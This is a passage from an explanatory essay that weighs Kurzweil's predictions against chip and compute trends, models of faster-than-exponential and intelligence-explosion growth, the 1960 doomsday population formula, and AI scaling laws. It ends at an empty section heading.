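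They could not establish what kind of faster growth it was. They fitted Kurzweil's double exponential, a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and two ordinary exponentials joined at a breakpoint. All three followed the past closely but gave very different forecasts. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the joined exponentials beat the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, and Kurzweil's curve did worse than the hyperbolic one in four. The differences were too small to show which curve was right. If the joined exponentials are right, computing sped up once, much as Nordhaus found, and no law makes it keep speeding up. The data come from a collection published in 2006, so they miss the later slowdown.

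### Chips in 2025 and 2026

The slowdown after 2005 had a physical cause. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could put more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. When power use stopped falling in step with transistor size, clock speeds stalled. Coyle and Hampton find that chips kept improving partly because manufacturers added processor cores, which help only when a task can be split up.

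Transistor density is still rising, but much more slowly than Moore's law would predict. Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, the A100, had 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The B200, which customers received in quantity in 2025, has 208 billion on two pieces, each about as large as manufacturing equipment allows. The transistor count almost quadrupled, but the number per square millimetre only about doubled. Doubling every two years would have raised density between four and six times. At the end of 2025, the chipmaker TSMC began volume production with its 2-nanometre process, which it advertises as around 15% denser than its predecessor.

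Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing AI chips deliver per dollar grows about 30% a year, doubling about every two and a half years. By this measure, consumer graphics cards have improved more slowly. The RTX 4090 launched in 2022 at $1,599 and the RTX 5090 in 2025 at $1,999. On ordinary single-precision arithmetic, both provide about 52 trillion operations per second for each $1,000 of launch price. The newer card is considerably better at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so the rate of progress depends on which kind of arithmetic is measured. Memory prices also rose steeply from late 2025, as data centres bought up the supply.

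These figures count against Kurzweil's second model. Spending on computing has grown enormously since 2005, especially for training AI, yet computing per dollar now improves more slowly than it did in the 1990s. Chipmakers have needed a growing research effort to sustain even this slower rate. GPUs do illustrate his idea of a handover, because engineers designed them for video games and then found them well suited to machine learning. But GPUs still use silicon transistors, and adopting them has reduced the slowdown without reversing it.

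### How far ahead a trend can be trusted

A skeptic can always ask why a trend should continue. Farmer and Lafond try to answer with numbers. They pretend to be at various dates in the past, forecast the costs of 53 technologies using only the data available then, and compare the forecasts with what happened. In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year is not made good later. The forecaster also has to estimate the average from a limited record, and any mistake grows with every year of the forecast. If K is the typical size of a shock and the record contains m yearly changes, the typical error τ years ahead is

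K√(τ + τ²/m).

For a technology with yearly shocks of 15% and a record of 15 changes, a five-year forecast will be within a factor of 1.5 of the true cost about two-thirds of the time. That factor grows to 2.8 after 20 years and to about 7 after 44 years, the time from Kurzweil's essay to 2045. A sevenfold error represents less than three years of progress if computing doubles every year, and under nine years if it doubles every three. Kurzweil similarly says that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's capacity would move his dates only slightly.

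This works only if the average rate stays the same. Trends do break, and Farmer and Lafond include such cases in their tests, but they conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This supports forecasting for technologies in general, but less strongly for one whose growth is approaching a physical limit.

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. In the table below, all three quantities start at 1 and at first double every year. One has no limit, and the others are S-curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000.

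| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years, the lowest and highest values differ by 3%, which ordinary noise would hide. By year 15, they differ by a factor of more than thirty. No statistical method can recover the ceiling from the first five years of noisy data, so a forecaster needs other information, such as how small a transistor can physically be.

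Kurzweil accepts all this for any single paradigm, and predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, but he expects another S-curve to begin. He bases this on four previous shifts between paradigms, all in one industry, and other industries have waited a long time for theirs. A reader of the economics site Econlib (2005) gives the example of aircraft. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 and Boeing was building the 747 by 1968, but the 787 that followed decades later was only an improvement on it. Whether computing gets a successor to the silicon chip depends on physics and engineering, and can't be inferred from the curve of past progress.

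### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known case against Kurzweil in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*. They pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics and that such trends can stop. Their main argument was that faster hardware would not produce human-level intelligence without the right software, and they thought writing that software would require a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works. They argued that this understanding does not accelerate as chips do, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

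Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that most scientific laws are not laws of physics in Allen's sense. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, describe a gas reliably although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Similarly, many unpredictable research projects can add up to a smooth trend. This is a fair defence of trends in general, but the laws of thermodynamics hold for a gas because of a known mechanism, and the mechanism Kurzweil proposes for computing doesn't fit the data since 2005.

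On software, Kurzweil argued that the brain is less complicated than Allen supposed. The genome contains about 800 million bytes, but it is so repetitive that it compresses to a small fraction of that. An essay in Kurzweil's 2020 selection puts the compressed size at 23 million bytes, which is smaller than Microsoft Word. The brain's initial design can't contain more information than the genome that specifies it, so much of its wiring must repeat a few patterns. This limits the length of the design, but a short design can still be very hard to understand. Researchers would also have to understand the chemistry of the living cell, through which the genome acts.

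Neither Kurzweil nor Allen and Greaves foresaw how AI would improve. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the brain the most compelling route to intelligent software and predicted that tiny robots would scan the brain from inside by 2030. Developers instead trained large neural networks on text and other data. The resulting systems can write, program and prove theorems, though no one has worked out how people do these things. This weakens Allen and Greaves's argument more than Kurzweil's, because they thought progress had to wait for a scientific understanding of human thought. Progress could still slow in a similar way if each improvement in AI takes more research than the one before.

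### Dated predictions

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second (2 × 10¹⁶) and expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. The fastest machines passed that speed in 2012 or 2013. He expected $1,000 to buy the same capacity around 2023. In 2025, the RTX 5090 fell short of that forecast by a factor of nearly 400 in single-precision arithmetic. The shortfall was still a factor of about twelve by Nvidia's most favorable figure, which counts very low-precision operations and assumes that the chip can skip many of them. Inflation since 2001 accounts for a factor of about two. If performance per dollar improved by 30% a year, the larger gap would take more than twenty years to close, and the smaller one nine or ten.

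Kurzweil's forecasts about daily life were less accurate. He expected glasses and contact lenses to project displays onto our retinas by 2009. In 2001 he predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, but it has risen far more slowly.

The economist Arnold Kling proposed a broader test in 2005, which the Econlib page discusses. He reasoned that if innovation doubled every decade, productivity growth should double too, from 3.5% a year to 7% in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025. US productivity grew by less than 2% a year in the decade to 2025. One commenter had already objected that twice as much innovation need not mean twice the productivity growth if returns to research are falling. If so, innovation may still have doubled every decade, but its acceleration would matter much less to the economy than Kurzweil suggests.

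Kurzweil's two most famous dates have changed little. In his first book, from the 1980s, he predicted that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. He later settled on 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and he kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he means that by 2029 a machine will match people at every human ability, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI.

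The prediction for 2029 looked eccentric to many people in 2001 and no longer does. Taken literally, it will be false if AI still lacks even one skill, such as one needed in a kitchen or on a building site. If it does come true, Kurzweil will deserve more credit for the date than for his reasoning. Cheap hardware arrived later than he expected, and the software did not come from scanning brains. Much larger spending and better training methods compensated for both.

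There is much less evidence for judging Kurzweil's prediction of a billionfold increase in intelligence by 2045, and nobody has a unit in which to measure it. If we use computing as a stand-in and start from human level in 2029, a billionfold increase requires thirty doublings in sixteen years, or one about every six and a half months. Computing per dollar would grow about 65,000-fold over those years if it doubled annually, as Kurzweil believed in 2001, but only about 67-fold at the recent rate of 30% a year. Larger budgets and better algorithms could make up part of the difference. But to meet the 2045 date, something would have to improve much faster than chips, and the history of computing costs gives no reason to expect that by then.

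## Growth that is faster than exponential

AI research could improve much faster than chips do if AI systems carried it out, because each advance would then help to produce the next. The simplest equation for this kind of feedback is

dA/dt = k·A^p.

In the equation dA/dt = k·A^p, A is the level of whatever is growing, such as the ability of AI systems, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and k is a constant. The growth exponent p determines how much the current level affects the speed. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k·A^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. If p is exactly 1, the rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential.

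In the table below, A starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10% a year.

| Growth exponent p | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 15 | Year 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1 (exponential) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 16 | 400 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10 | infinite since year 10 | infinite since year 10 |

The curves are close together at year 5, and by year 10 one of them has reached infinity. To find the date when this happens, we put everything that involves A on one side, A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from the starting level A₀. For p above 1, this gives

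1/A₀^(p−1) − 1/A^(p−1) = (p−1)·k·t.

As A grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero. A therefore becomes infinite at the time

t* = 1/[(p−1)·g₀],

where g₀ = k·A₀^(p−1) is the initial growth rate. With g₀ at 10% a year, t* is 10 years for p = 2, 20 years for p = 1.5, 100 years for p = 1.1 and 1,000 years for p = 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed the same pattern. As Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, puts it, the infinity recedes as the exponent approaches 1 but "never actually goes away".

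Doubling times explain this result. When p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the table, the first takes five years, the second takes two and a half, and so on, so the infinitely many doublings take ten years in total. For any p above 1, each doubling takes 1/2^(p−1) as long as the one before, so the total is still finite.

The philosopher Toby Ord explains how AI could push p above 1. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes, many recent models begin with an equation from the economics of research:

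dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and L is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra researchers help, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1−β, so growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, their labour is L = C·A, the available computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software. With C held fixed, the exponent becomes

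p = 1 + λ − β,

which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. (Ord writes r for this exponent, a letter that other researchers use for a different quantity.) He points out that A measures only efficiency in this model, so what explodes is the supply of labour and not necessarily its intelligence.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with p = 1.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every four and a half months. With these values, the formula for t* puts the infinity less than 17 months away. The paper offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast, since nobody knows p precisely.

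### When computers do the research

Kurzweil's basic model of computing has p = 1 because he assumed that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) worked out what happens if innovations multiply computing power instead of adding to it.

In his model, each new unit of knowledge W multiplies computer speed V by the same factor, so V = e^W. While a fixed number of people do the research, knowledge grows steadily and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, at a pace proportional to their speed, the equation becomes dV/dt = V². This is the case p = 2, and it reaches infinity. Moravec thought it most realistic to include both people and computers:

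dV/dt = V + V².

While V is small, the V² term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. The term begins to dominate once computers contribute about as much as people do. Measurements from only the early part of the curve would look like an ordinary Moore's law.

Moravec admitted that V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he tried weaker assumptions, the infinity remained if computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, but disappeared if computing power was proportional to knowledge, as Kurzweil had assumed. Hal Finney, whom the economist Robin Hanson quotes in a mailing-list message (Hanson, 1999), doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating more and more machines. Both would lower p, but we can't tell from his objection whether p would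 fall below 1.

An earlier model, from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, took spending into account. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when human computer scientists do the work. If artificial researchers doubled the size of the research community, the cost would halve every two years. Let c be the size of this community, starting at 1, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. His assumptions combine into

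dc/dt = R + 0.087(c² − 1).

Because of the c² term, any positive amount of spending eventually leads to infinity. R = 1 means a year's spending, at the starting price, would buy machines equal to the whole human community. At that level, infinity arrives in less than five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the time less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, since infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. But he did expect the research community to grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years in the second case.

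Ord gives a simpler version of Solomonoff's idea. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months and the fourth three. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and at the end of year 4, computers are infinitely fast. The last part of this story is absurd. Ten doublings are complete about a day and a half before the end of year 4, and twenty are complete two minutes before it. The next doubling would have to take one minute, including the design, manufacture and installation of new chips.

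Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings are unchanged and end after three years and nine months. The fifth also takes three months, so at the end of year 4 computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. From then on, speed grows at a steady rate of 16-fold a year, reaching 512 times the starting speed by the end of year 5 and 8,192 times by the end of year 6.

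A floor on the doubling time turns the infinity into exponential growth, but the change is still very fast. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, 16-fold growth took eight years. The new pace depends heavily on the floor. If a doubling could never take less than a year, speed would go on doubling every year, but with a floor of one month it would grow 4,096-fold a year.

### Between exponential and infinite

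In the equation dA/dt = k·A^p, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation, because a growth rate can keep rising forever without A becoming infinite.

Suppose A grows at a speed f(A) that depends only on its current level. A small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If the integral is finite, as it is for f(A) = A², A reaches infinity at a definite date. The integral is infinite for f(A) = A·log A, so A stays finite at every date even though its proportional growth rate, log A, rises without limit.

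In this second case, the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far, so the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of those fractions grows without limit, whereas the sum of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never exceeds 2. If the first doubling takes two years and later ones shrink like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, sixteenfold growth takes a little over four years and millionfold growth about seven. A is then a double exponential of time, like Kurzweil's curve for computing.

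Ord can imagine AI research following A·log A, where A is the number of AI researchers. If each researcher becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results, total output could grow a little faster than the number of researchers. But he thinks only a narrow range of conditions would produce this, because even a mild tendency for ideas to get harder to find would make growth slower. Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite would be little more than a curiosity if improvements fed back instantly.

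### Generation time

Someone has to design, train and test an AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. He argues that researchers have neglected it, although it strongly affects how an intelligence explosion would unfold.

Suppose A grows by A² in every generation. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one generation. In the step-by-step version, A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of steps fit into any period and each step adds a finite amount. The same is true for any other growth rule, as long as the generation time is fixed or has a minimum. Li and colleagues get the same result from a model with a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it.

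Growth can be fast even when the generation time is fixed. With generations of six months, the sequence above passes three million in two and a half years. Its doubling time keeps shrinking because each generation contains more doublings than the last. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential, but growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

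Ord proves that A can become infinite in a finite time only if two conditions hold. First, generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period (he calls this the Zeno condition). Second, the gains must add up without limit. Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, which Ord illustrates with two extreme cases. In one, generation n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The times add up without limit, so A does not become infinite in a finite time. In the other, generation n takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. The times have a finite sum but the gains do not, so A does become infinite.

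These examples also show how little the distinction can matter in practice. If both processes start at 1, the first passes 10^600 after four generations, or about two units of time, when the second has reached only about 3. The first would be far more alarming to live through, even though only the second reaches infinity in a finite time.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could approach zero. Developing a successor to today's chip-making machines can take decades, and designing a better training run takes months. An AI system can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He therefore regards the following four phases as a plausible course for an intelligence explosion:

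1. Human researchers drive progress, and AI ability grows exponentially.
2. AI systems do more and more of the research. The generation time falls, and the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. AI ability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows down.

This sequence assumes that each generation improves AI by the same percentage. If the gains per generation also increased, growth would keep accelerating in the third phase. The ceiling could come from the limits of computer hardware, from a lack of training data or from intelligence itself, so it could be far below the best possible mind. Ord finds such an explosion credible but thinks it probably won't happen, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of an interview with him.

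### Why measurements cannot settle the matter

Suppose a measure of AI ability, A, grows by 10% in one month and 20% in the next, and its monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points. Ord notes that A will then grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It will be more than a thousand times its starting level after a year and trillions of times after two, but it will never become infinite. In the simple equation with p, by contrast, a rising growth rate always means that A becomes infinite in a finite time.

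Measurements over a limited period can't settle whether a process reaches infinity, because that depends on its whole future course, including generation times and gains that nobody has observed yet. Ord still counts such measurements as evidence. If doubling the ability of AI systems has so far more than doubled the speed of progress, an explosion becomes more likely, but a later slowdown could prevent it. Likewise, weak returns now don't rule out stronger ones later.

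Even a much easier question takes a lot of data to answer. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows much more than real observers do. This observer knows the initial pace of research, sees each improvement as soon as it arrives, and only has to choose between a constant pace and one particular acceleration. With p = 1.39 and improvements of 10% each, their formula implies that the observer needs about 29 improvements to keep the risk of error at 5%. By then ability has grown sixteenfold, and on average about 11 of the 17 months before the infinity have passed.

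Whether growth appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually rate on the Elo scale. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of beating a given opponent. An accelerating curve can become a straight line, or even a slowing one, on another reasonable scale. Growth that reaches infinity on a certain date is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because the logarithm of the quantity also becomes infinite on that date.

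### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

People have tested growth of this kind against history, and the best-known attempt concerned the human population. In most species, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that it might do the opposite for people, who can communicate and work together against nature. They let the growth rate rise with the size of the population and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

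N = 179 billion / τ^0.99,

where τ is the number of years left until late 2026. In other words, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the years remaining. The growth exponent p is almost exactly 2, and the curve typically misses the estimates by only 7%. Their title named Friday, 13 November 2026 as the day when the population would become infinite, although the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. They joked that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve to death but be squeezed to death.

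For decades the curve did well. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*, and according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. But for 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, and there were fewer than 8 billion. A month before the date on which the formula predicts an infinite population, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite. The formula gave about two trillion people for that time.

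The growth rate fell below the curve much earlier than the total did. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, then began to fall. By 1990, the formula required 2.7%, and actual growth was about 1.7%. Because the population had been well above the curve in the 1970s, the slower growth took some twenty years to show in the total. Someone who checked only the total would have kept believing in the trend long after its cause had weakened.

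The precise date was less certain than the close fit suggested. *End of the world in 2026?* describes a slightly different version of the curve that also fits reasonably well but reaches infinity around 2100.

### Why the trend broke

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the hyperbola. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a version in which output depends on technology and population. The population grows until output per person is just enough to live on. Technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population, because more people have more ideas. Better technology then feeds more people, who improve technology faster. These assumptions make dL/dt proportional to L², where L is the population, so p is again 2.

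Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over most of a million years. He also had evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. By about 1500, the larger the region, the denser its population and the more advanced its technology, as his model predicts. There were only a few regions, and they differed in many other ways, but this pattern suggests that larger populations produced more innovation.

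The loop broke when more output stopped leading to more people. As countries became richer, parents had fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition, and the extra output went into higher living standards instead. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this explains why growth in the world economy accelerated over 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the past 150. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains the steady rate. If ideas get harder to find, the population has to grow exponentially just to keep growth exponential.

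Even if parents had kept having large families, the curve could not have lasted. *1960: The Year The Singularity Was* points out that a human population can't do much more than double in each generation. With 25-year generations, that limits growth to about 2.8% a year, and the doomsday formula required more than this from about 1991. Human generations can't be shorter than a firm minimum, so on Ord's analysis an infinite population was never possible.

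Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied world economic output since 10,000 BCE instead of population. His model, which allows for random shocks, fitted history well, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what it predicted from earlier data. A simple exponential fitted badly, because the economy once took many centuries to double and now takes decades. The model makes infinite output nearly certain, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman interprets this as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable, not as a literal forecast, and he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

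In 2000, Hanson had instead described much the same history as a series of exponential "modes". The economy doubled about every 224,000 years in the first mode, hunting, and about every 900 years in the second, farming. In the third, industry, it doubled more than a hundred times faster than in farming. Over a long period, a few successively faster exponentials look like one hyperbola, and two transitions are too few to tell the two patterns apart, especially as the figures for ancient times are largely guesswork. Hanson's account easily fits the steady growth since the late nineteenth century, whereas a hyperbola fits it only if the demographic transition is brought in as an explanation. But if another mode arrived and the jump in growth were as large as before, the economy would double within weeks or even days.

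AI could repair the broken link, because a company can use its income to buy computers and run more copies of a program, without waiting years for children to grow up. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth would become likely if minds could be copied. Population history supports this only in part. It is evidence that a loop between people and ideas can make growth accelerate for thousands of years, but p was near 2 when the researchers were human and could be quite different for AI.

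### What an infinity in a model predicts

Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects a real quantity to become infinite. If an equation gives an infinite value at a certain date, it must stop being accurate before then. Sandberg quotes the researchers Johansen and Sornette, who hold that such singularities foreshadow "an important transition or change of regime". The equation can't be used to predict what the new regime will be. For the human population, it was a gentle slowdown in growth that began more than fifty years before the predicted date of the infinity.

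The equation also doesn't determine how high the quantity will rise. In the first table, the curve with p = 2 reaches infinity in year 10. If growth stops at a ceiling of 10 times the starting level, the curve gets there in year 9. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, it gets there less than four days before the end of year 10. A hundredfold difference in how far AI could go would thus change the date by only about a year, so people can agree about when an explosion would happen and still disagree widely about what it would produce.

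Li and colleagues show that the date of the infinity would remain uncertain even if we knew p and every other number in their model. Improvements arrive at random in the model, so some histories reach the infinity much sooner than others. The uncertainty about the time remaining shrinks as the infinity approaches, but only in proportion to that time. A forecaster would be as unsure in percentage terms two months before the expected date as two years before it.

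Some measures could actually become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite if the system's reliability reaches 100%. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, and it could become infinite if a model completed every task of the kind METR tests, however long. Such a model might still learn slowly from new examples or lack originality, and other models could be far more capable.

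Progress could also be worryingly fast without ever becoming infinite. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast but doesn't change the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade of progress, with no singularity and no further acceleration after the initial speed-up.

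## How growth in computing becomes growth in AI ability

Kurzweil expected cheaper chips to bring AI to human level. Chips did get cheaper, but AI companies have gained far more computing power by buying more of them and running them for longer. They have also found training methods that need less computing for the same result. How much more capable AI systems become depends on how much models improve with extra computing, and these improvements can look steady or explosive depending on the scale researchers use to measure them.

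### Where the computing power comes from

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and about a ten-thousandfold increase in total. The cost of training grows about 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips grows by 49% a year. Multiplying the two gives growth in compute of about 5.2-fold a year, which is consistent with the fivefold estimate.

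Because these factors multiply, we can compare their contributions by taking logarithms. The logarithm of 1.49 is about a quarter of the logarithm of 5, so the trend Kurzweil described, more computing per dollar, accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute. On its own, that trend would have taken 23 years to produce the ten-thousandfold increase, which took less than six.

Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into physical causes. Each year, developers used chips that were 1.41 times as fast, used 1.69 times as many of them and trained for 1.53 times as long. Longer training uses the chips for more hours, which accounts for part of the 3.5-fold annual growth in cost. Spending per day of training grew about 2.3-fold a year.

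| Source of growth in training compute | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | 1.49-fold | about 24% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | about 26% |
| More spending per day of training | about 2.3-fold | about 50% |

The split is rough because the trends cover different years and the figure for chips is uncertain. Epoch AI gives an interval of 36% to 66% a year, which would make the chips' share anything from a fifth to a little under a third. The figure for chips is well above the 30% a year that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, partly because the new method weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Performance per dollar was almost flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the average is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100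 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, so it delivers 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also growth of about 49% a year.

Training length and spending, the other two sources of growth, can't keep rising at the same rate for long. If training runs take three months now and lengthen by 53% a year, they will last more than a year within four years, and a competitor who starts later, with better chips and methods, might finish first. Epoch AI warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster. If costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $500 billion in five years. Epoch AI thinks the trends can continue through 2030. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* gives roughly the same date but stresses that further scaling after that would cost trillions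 of dollars.

### Better algorithms and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than compute, and estimates vary widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues compared language models published between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. This implies that efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

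Prices give another estimate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Better hardware accounts for a factor of 1.49, which leaves 3.4 to 6.7, and part of that could come from suppliers accepting lower profits. These are also prices for running a model, and a method that makes a model cheaper to run doesn't necessarily make it cheaper to train.

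Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance milestone chosen. The fastest falls can't represent the general pace of algorithmic progress. They may reflect the period just after an expensive model reaches a milestone, when cheaper models catch up, which is easier once somebody has shown how.

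If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, doubling about every three months. With Ho's full range for efficiency, effective compute could grow between 9-fold and 27-fold a year. On the middle estimate, better value from chips contributes only about a seventh of this growth.

Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. But some methods help mainly at large scale, and others may produce abilities that older methods would never have reached at any practical size. The product, effective compute, is therefore a useful summary, but no one can measure it directly.

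### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used in training. For language models, performance usually means the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text. The loss is low when the model gives the correct word a high probability.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling laws for language models in 2020. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula that separates the size of the model from the amount of training data:

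L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of words or word parts in the training data. A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict every word of a text.

Training compute, C, is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer divides a larger budget between model size and data in the best way, the avoidable part of the loss, L − E, is proportional to C^(−0.15). Ten times as much compute therefore leaves about 70% of the avoidable loss, a hundred times leaves 49%, and a thousand times leaves 35%.

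Each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of what is left, so the absolute improvement gets smaller each time, from 30 percentage points to 21 and then 15. On a logarithmic scale the steps are equal. Benchmarks often show something similar, and a simple way to write it is

ability = a + b·log₁₀ C,

where b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, log₁₀ C rises by 0.7 a year and ability rises by 0.7b. An exponential input has produced a straight line. Ability would accelerate only if compute grew faster than exponentially or if b increased, for instance because of a new training method.

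The same formula shows how much of the pace depends on spending. When effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, ability rises by about 1.2b a year. If training budgets stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still increase effective compute about 4.5-fold a year, and ability would rise at a little over half its current pace. With better chips alone, it would rise at about 15% of that pace. The first estimate assumes that algorithms would improve as quickly without larger budgets, which is doubtful because researchers need computers to test their ideas.

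Scaling laws are patterns observed in past training runs, and no known theory guarantees that they will continue. They also predict a model's loss much better than they predict which tasks it will be able to do.

### Elo ratings and odds of winning

A straight line on one scale can be an exponential on another, as in Ord's example of chess programs. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year on an opponent that never improves. Its rating would rise in a straight line, but ignoring draws, its odds of beating that opponent would grow tenfold every eight years.

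| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

We could truthfully describe this program's progress as steady, exponential or slowing down, depending on how we measure it. Before we can say that AI is accelerating, we need to know what a unit of the chosen measure means, and the two most popular measures of general AI progress have very different units.

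### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

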